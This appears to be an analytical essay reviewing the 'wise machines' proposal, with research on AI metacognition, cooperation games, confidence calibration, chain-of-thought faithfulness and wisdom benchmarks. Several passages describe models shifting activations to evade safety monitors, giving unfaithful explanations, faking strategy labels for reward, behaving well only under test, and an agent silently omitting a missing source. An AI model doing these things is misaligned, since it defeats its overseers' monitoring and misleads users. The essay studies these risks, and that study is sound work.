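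The same reasoning creates a difficulty for wise machines. A single trading system that sells when it is unsure may be prudent, but if thousands of similar systems become unsure together, their sales could crash the market. An exchange's rule for pausing trade might prevent this, but making each AI humble would not. Grossmann also describes an experiment in which people became less supportive of a carbon tax after learning about a green-energy "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented. If the promise of wise AI similarly weakened support for regulation, the public could be less safe even if the AI improved.

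Institutions also have limits, because they restrain people who fear fines, prison or losing an election, and an AI system may not fear any of these. Governments can still penalise the company that runs the system, but only while the company remains in control of it.

### Can an AI reason wisely and still have bad goals?

The most direct responses to the paper appeared on online forums for alignment researchers, not in journals. *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"* calls it insightful to treat metacognition as the part of wisdom that AI lacks. It also praises the paper's idea of a "virtuous cycle", in which each of the four benefits strengthens the others. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* is similarly hopeful, but as its title indicates, the same skills would also make AI more powerful, which complicates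 the argument for safety.

The main named critic is Seth Herd, who worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for about two decades before turning to alignment. He objects that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it itself. The other three objections here come from comparing the paper with the research it relies on.

Herd made his argument before the paper appeared, in reply to Melanie Mitchell, who later co-authored it. In a public debate on AI risk, Mitchell discussed an imaginary AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humanity. She called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", because a machine smarter than people in every way would surely understand why they had made the request. In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Herd replies that goals guide actions and are different from knowledge. A comment on a summary of the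 wise-machines preprint linked to his essay in November 2024.

Fraud shows how the objection applies to wisdom. A skilled fraudster knows the limits of his knowledge (intellectual humility), imagines how a scheme could fail (scenario flexibility) and sees the situation through the victim's eyes (perspective seeking), all of which make the fraud more likely to succeed. Johnson and colleagues noted in 2024 that an AI aligned with its user is dangerous if the user is a criminal, and their published paper leaves open whether wiser AI would reduce malicious use or make it worse.

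The best reply comes partly from Herd himself, who calls the fallacy only partial. He thinks developers could pause training once a model understands an idea such as human flourishing, and then make that idea its goal. The model's understanding would then help with alignment, because developers could point to a concept it already had instead of defining one from scratch. Metacognition might similarly help by leading an AI to notice unclear instructions and ask about them. But in both cases someone must first give the AI a reason to care about the answer, because metacognition alone does not supply one.

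The moral aspirations in the common wisdom model might provide such a reason, but the AI paper leaves them out of its definition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues suggest that serving the common good often benefits even selfish people, but they have in mind people who deal with the same partners repeatedly or whose reputation matters to others. Their best defence for leaving morality out is that metacognition is the part AI research has neglected, and that others can work on morality at the same time. That is reasonable for everyday failures, but in the catastrophic case the AI would be powerful enough not to need partners or a good reputation. It would then have no selfish reason to cooperate when people most needed it to.

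A focus on strategies still requires a choice of values. An AI that balances viewpoints must decide whose viewpoints count, and people disagree about whether to include animals, future generations and foreigners. The bias toward inaction also assumes that harm from acting is worse than harm from failing to act, which is a moral judgment. Suppose an AI that monitors a patient at home must decide whether to tell the family about a relapse. Telling them might violate the patient's privacy, but the patient might die if the AI stays silent. The bias toward inaction favours silence, and many people would disagree with that choice.

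Johnson and colleagues could answer that people agree more about good reasoning than about good outcomes. For example, opponents in a custody case may agree that the judge should hear both sides and admit any uncertainty. This is probably true, and it makes the proposal useful in many disputes. But it only reduces the disagreement about values, so the designers of a wise AI would still have to defend their choices.

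### Does wise reasoning make people cooperate?

Johnson and colleagues think wiser machines may not bring the dangers of smarter ones, because people with wise metacognition care more about the common good. Their main evidence is three online experiments from 2017, reported in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*. In these, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel tested whether thinking longer makes people more selfish, as some earlier studies had found, and whether wise reasoning changes this.

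Participants played a public goods game in groups of four. In the first experiment, each player received 40 cents and chose how much to put into a common pot. The organisers doubled the pot and divided it equally:

final amount = 40 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions) ÷ 4

A player therefore gets back only half a cent for each cent they contribute. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 80 cents. If one keeps everything while the others contribute fully, that player ends with 100 cents and the others with 60. Each player therefore earns more by holding back, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

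The first experiment had 634 participants. The researchers told some to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10 seconds, and gave a third group no time instruction. Participants also recalled a difficult experience with a friend and rated how wisely they had reasoned about it. Instructions to think longer reduced contributions among those with low wisdom scores, with borderline significance (p = 0.051). Among those with high scores, contributions rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.18). Wise reasoners gave more than others only when told to take their time.

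The second and third experiments were meant to produce wise reasoning instead of measuring it. In the second, 547 people thought about the game either in the first person or as an outside observer, the self-distancing method of the Solomon's paradox experiments. In the third, 464 people saw a banner on the survey page that read either "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". In both experiments, people who took longer gave less if they had the first-person or "here and now" version, but giving did not decline significantly among those with the observer or "bird's-eye view" version.

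| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Did the effect of thinking time differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 634 | High or low self-rated wise reasoning | Yes (p = 0.019) |
| 2 | 547 | Third-person or first-person thinking | Yes (p = 0.004) |
| 3 | 464 | "Bird's-eye view" or "here and now" banner | Yes (p = 0.011) |

In the University of Waterloo's *Want to co-operate effectively* (2017), Grossmann concluded that the effect of thinking time depends on how people use it. The results support this, but the evidence is modest. The effects were small to moderate, between 0.17 and 0.44 standard deviations, and participants played a single anonymous round for small sums of money. In the second and third experiments, the differences in the table are based on how long people chose to think, and people who take longer may differ in other ways. When the researchers assigned some participants to wait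 in the third experiment, the instruction had no significant direct effect on contributions with either banner.

The third experiment also suggests why the result may not apply to AI. Afterwards, participants listed what had guided their decisions. The longer people with the "bird's-eye view" banner thought, the more they mentioned moral concerns compared with the other group. Such concerns, together with words like "we" and "us", statistically accounted for the banner's effect. If these reports are accurate, stepping back helped people to cooperate by reminding them of things they already cared about. An AI without those concerns could step back just as far and still have no reason to share. However, people may have invented their reasons after deciding, as Chater's theory would predict.

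Defenders of wise AI can reply that wise reasoning might bring out concern for fairness and shared purpose in language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of such concerns. Johnson and colleagues say only that "perhaps" wise AI would have these qualities. They also note that AI wisdom could differ sharply from human wisdom, because human metacognition evolved largely to conserve limited mental effort and AI has far more computing power.

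### Tool or agent?

Johnson and colleagues have another answer to the worry that wise AI might turn out badly for people. They expect AI to stay "a collaborative tool" for the medium term, supporting human wisdom instead of replacing it or acting on its own. They added this assurance in the published version, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which describes AI as increasingly autonomous and as a new type of agent within society.

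It also fits poorly with the AI of 2026. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) reports that AI agents can now independently produce software that would take people hours of complex reasoning. "Collaborative" is still a fair word for much of this work, because people choose most of the tasks and can inspect the results. But an agent that works alone for hours makes many decisions that nobody approves individually. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* therefore says that alignment requires AI to act on human values even when nobody is monitoring it.

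Johnson and colleagues also compare building wise AI with the status quo, in which companies make models more capable without making them wiser. They concede that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt all progress, but they think it is clearly better than the status quo. But companies have other options, such as limiting what their agents may do without permission. For example, a person who must approve a payment can stop a mistake that a later review would only discover.

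## Can wise AI be built and tested?

Johnson and colleagues propose ways to train, design and test wise AI but have not yet tried any. Other researchers have measured several of the abilities these proposals depend on, mostly in tasks simpler than those that call for wisdom.

### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Johnson and colleagues object that the loss normally doesn't measure the reasoning behind an output.

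Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to move his forgetful mother into a care home. He wants her to be safe, his sister wants her to stay at home, and nobody has asked the mother. A good reply would advise him to ask her. One model might give this advice because it detected that her view was missing, and another because human raters like advice to talk things over. Training rewards both equally. The second model's weakness appears only in a different case, such as a mother who has left the gas on twice this week, where it would still recommend a long family discussion.

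Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn rules of thumb mainly from experience, but that metacognition is largely evolved. If so, more practice might teach a model more rules without teaching it when to use them.

One of their proposals splits training into two stages. The model first learns to name the strategy a situation calls for, such as perspective seeking in the care-home case or acting on what the family already knows in the gas case. It then learns to carry out that strategy. In the care-home case, it would have to ask what the mother has said about leaving home, and a remark that everyone's feelings matter would not count.

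The other proposal trains both skills together. The model states its strategy and gives its advice, and it earns a reward only if both are right. It would get nothing if it named perspective seeking but then told the man to book a room, or if it gave good advice but named the wrong strategy. In both proposals, trainers could compare the model with a wise person or judge whether its explanation is acceptable.

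The strategy a model names is also an output, so a model could learn to write "perspective seeking" above advice that it produced in some other way. Judging explanations by whether people accept them makes this problem worse, because a false explanation can be very plausible. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found evidence that training a model with reward models, which score its responses, makes its explanations less faithful. Still, faking the right pair of strategy and advice would be harder across thousands of varied cases than in a few familiar ones.

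### Checkpoints, source ratings and cross-checks

Johnson and colleagues doubt that training alone will be enough, so they also list six speculative changes to the design of AI systems, including checkpoints, source ratings and cross-checks.

A checkpoint interrupts the system when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Extra components estimate the model's uncertainty, for instance from how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words, and check whether its answer fits earlier ones. Engineers set the threshold using cases with known answers. If the threshold is 80 percent and an assistant is only 60 percent confident that an insurance policy covers floods, it would stop and either try again or request outside verification.

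This works only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish calibration from sensitivity. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 75 percent of the time when it reports 75 percent confidence, and sensitive if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that reports 70 percent confidence in every answer, and gets 70 percent right, is perfectly calibrated but useless for a checkpoint that has to stop wrong answers, because it is equally confident in right and wrong ones.

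Researchers often measure sensitivity by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sensitivity gives 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident. Larger models tend to do better, but *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. It also cites evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them. The probabilities inside a model usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does, which favours checkpoints.

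Training can improve a model's confidence estimates, but the gains carry over unevenly to other tasks. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, raised the AUC on that test from 0.57 to 0.72. Training on trivia raised it only to 0.59, and training on a different kind of confidence task left it at 0.57. Training on a mixture of knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions raised the AUC on medical questions from 0.67 to 0.75. Choosing a strategy is more complicated than estimating confidence, so a model that learned to choose strategies in family disputes might not choose well in workplace disputes.

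Source ratings would make a system trust its sources according to their record. Each source starts with a reliability score, which the system updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a system is 80 percent sure that a news site is reliable. Reliable sites get 10 percent of their claims wrong, and unreliable ones get 50 percent wrong. If the site then makes an error, the new probability that it is reliable is:

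(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A second error would lower it to 0.14, while a correct claim would raise it to 0.59. The calculation is simple, but it depends on knowing whether the claim was wrong. Johnson and colleagues would also lower a source's score when it leads to contradictions within the system, but a system with mistaken beliefs would then downgrade sources that were right. Ratings also can't settle questions of value. They could help the man decide which website to trust about dementia, but not how to weigh his mother's safety against her independence.

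Cross-checking requires several models to agree on an important output, or an answer to hold up in a debate between separately trained models. If three models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only 0.1 percent of questions. If they always make the same errors, the figure is 10 percent and the check adds nothing. Spiro's forecasting study found that real models can be closer to the second case. Liu and colleagues describe research in which debating models began overconfident, became more certain as they argued, and reported confidence levels that could not all be right.

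### Can models observe and explain their own reasoning?

A model that manages its own strategies needs some access to its own internal processes. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families have such access. They gave each model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They chose one pattern of activation and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to how strongly it produced that pattern. After seeing a series of labelled sentences, the model had to label a new one.

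The models' accuracy improved with more examples. They did best when the pattern matched the difference between moral and immoral behaviour, and less well when it had no clear meaning. They did much worse than an ideal observer could have with the same information, which suggests that they can monitor only some of their activations.

But even these results may overstate how well the models can observe their own activations. A model could label a sentence as immoral by reading the sentence, without access to its activations. Patterns with no clear meaning are harder to guess this way, but their labels still depend on the text. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that the task reveals more metacognition than ordinary learning from examples does.

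They also found that models could shift their activations towards a requested label, and that larger models generally did so more strongly. A model with this ability might evade a safety system that looks for dangerous patterns in its activations, so better metacognition could make AI harder to supervise.

A model that can observe its own processes may still describe them falsely. Ji-An and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly through an internal mechanism for sums near 92. When the researchers asked how, the model described steps it had not used.

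Many studies of this problem examine the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into this text or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, the written steps probably did not determine the answer. On most tasks they studied, larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning.

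Newer models have improved on this. Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checked whether models influenced by the cue admitted it. The reasoning models admitted it much more reliably than all the other models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test was artificial and covered only one kind of influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead, as when a model argues that one river is longer than another, then argues the opposite when the question is reversed. Reasoning models were again more faithful, but not entirely.

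Johnson and colleagues' claim that models make up their explanations is now too sweeping. According to Liu and colleagues, models such as GPT-5 can report how heavily they weighted different factors in a decision about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not do. But a true account can still leave out the factor that mattered most. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that such omissions make models hard to monitor, and that the problem varies sharply between model families.

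### Do current models plan and admit ignorance?

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the basic design of LLMs may limit their metacognition. An LLM predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and information passes through its layers in only one direction. The researchers acknowledge that models can plan a little, for example by choosing a rhyme in advance, but say that models lack explicit planning.

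This describes how a model produces a single token, but it no longer describes what a reasoning model does over a whole task. Such a model can write a plan, and each word of the plan becomes part of its input, so the results of its later layers reach its earlier ones through the text. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models often reflect on their work as they go, and that this improves their accuracy. AI agents that write software for hours also need a way to track what they have done and what remains. Models are still poor at dividing limited effort between several problems, or at deciding when to give up on one.

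The claim that models struggle to admit ignorance has held up better. Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models still largely fail to express their internal uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this is partly because people prefer answers that sound certain, and developers train models on people's preferences. But models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully when researchers rewarded accurate self-assessment during training or told the models that they had good metacognition.

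An AI agent could also fail to report something it does know. Suppose an agent is writing a report and cannot find one of the files it needs. If it finishes the report without mentioning this, the user has no way to know that a source was missing.

### Designing a test of wisdom

To measure wisdom in AI, Johnson and colleagues would start with the social dilemmas that psychologists give to people. A wise answer depends on context, so they would write new, more detailed versions. They would score the reasoning as well as the outcome. Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own conduct. For example, a manager might ask an AI agent to search staff email for signs that employees plan to form a union. To answer well, the agent would have to consider the employees' interests and the limits of what it knows about the law, then decide whether to refuse, ask someone or go ahead.

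New dilemmas are necessary because models may have been trained on the published ones. Johnson and colleagues recommend changing the details of a problem while keeping its structure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses rewording as one of three checks for such contamination in six leading models. But models have probably also been trained on the research that explains how raters score wise reasoning, so they may recognise what raters look for in any dilemma, even a reworded one.

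Human raters are slow and expensive, so Johnson and colleagues would let models do the scoring if their scores agree with people's. Requiring agreement is sensible, but it does not show that the scores are right, since people and models might both overrate cautious language. Models may also score their own responses too highly. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which ten models respond to 20 real conflicts from Reddit and then grade their own and each other's responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

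The closest existing test to the one they propose appears to be *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed criteria for a good analysis, and a language model checks whether a response meets them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68.2 and 71.9 percent on a sample of 100 dilemmas. They argue that this underrates the models. When they asked the models to write their own criteria, the models' lists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' criteria. They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

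Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the scoring was flawed, but writing a list of considerations may be too easy to count as a test of wisdom. The lists from LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 percent of the philosophers' points, while its analyses of the dilemmas scored only 54.4 percent. Someone facing a dilemma also has to decide which considerations matter most, and Zhu and Lazar accept that this is a separate ability.

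### Sounding humble and being humble

A model can write "I may be wrong" without being any more careful. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers described the general difficulty as the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend tests designed to expose imitation as well as tests of competence.

*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) offers a practical way to test AI for wisdom, which is to change the situation and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an official asks an AI whether to publish some health statistics. If an audit then finds that readers could identify individual patients, the AI should change its advice. If the official next repeats the request more forcefully but gives no new reason, the AI should keep its revised advice. Raters score each response from 0 to 4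 on several criteria. Mentioning a consideration that has no effect on the decision scores at most 1, and cautious words alone score nothing. A model that repeats a bad decision gets no credit for consistency.

This is a better test of humility than counting hedges, because it requires doubt to affect what the model does. Piran has not yet validated it. The evidence so far is three simulations of the scoring method and 71 records scored with an earlier version. A model could also learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests. But if it also revised its decisions appropriately in ordinary use, its users would have most of what they need from humility, whatever was happening inside the model.

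### Progress on facts and on values

Most of the measured progress has been on tasks with a checkable answer. Researchers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy or whether it admits that a hint influenced it, so developers can reward improvement. The care-home dilemma has no agreed answer to reward, and better reasoning does not automatically help with such problems.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six economic games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models consistently cooperated less. In Grossmann's first cooperation experiment, instructions to think longer lowered contributions only among people with low wisdom scores, so the reasoning models behaved more like that group. The comparison with people is loose, because a model may treat such a game as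 a puzzle about earning the most money.

Models can also lack context adaptability. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A model with this weakness might change its advice about the mother because her son mentioned a bad day at work.
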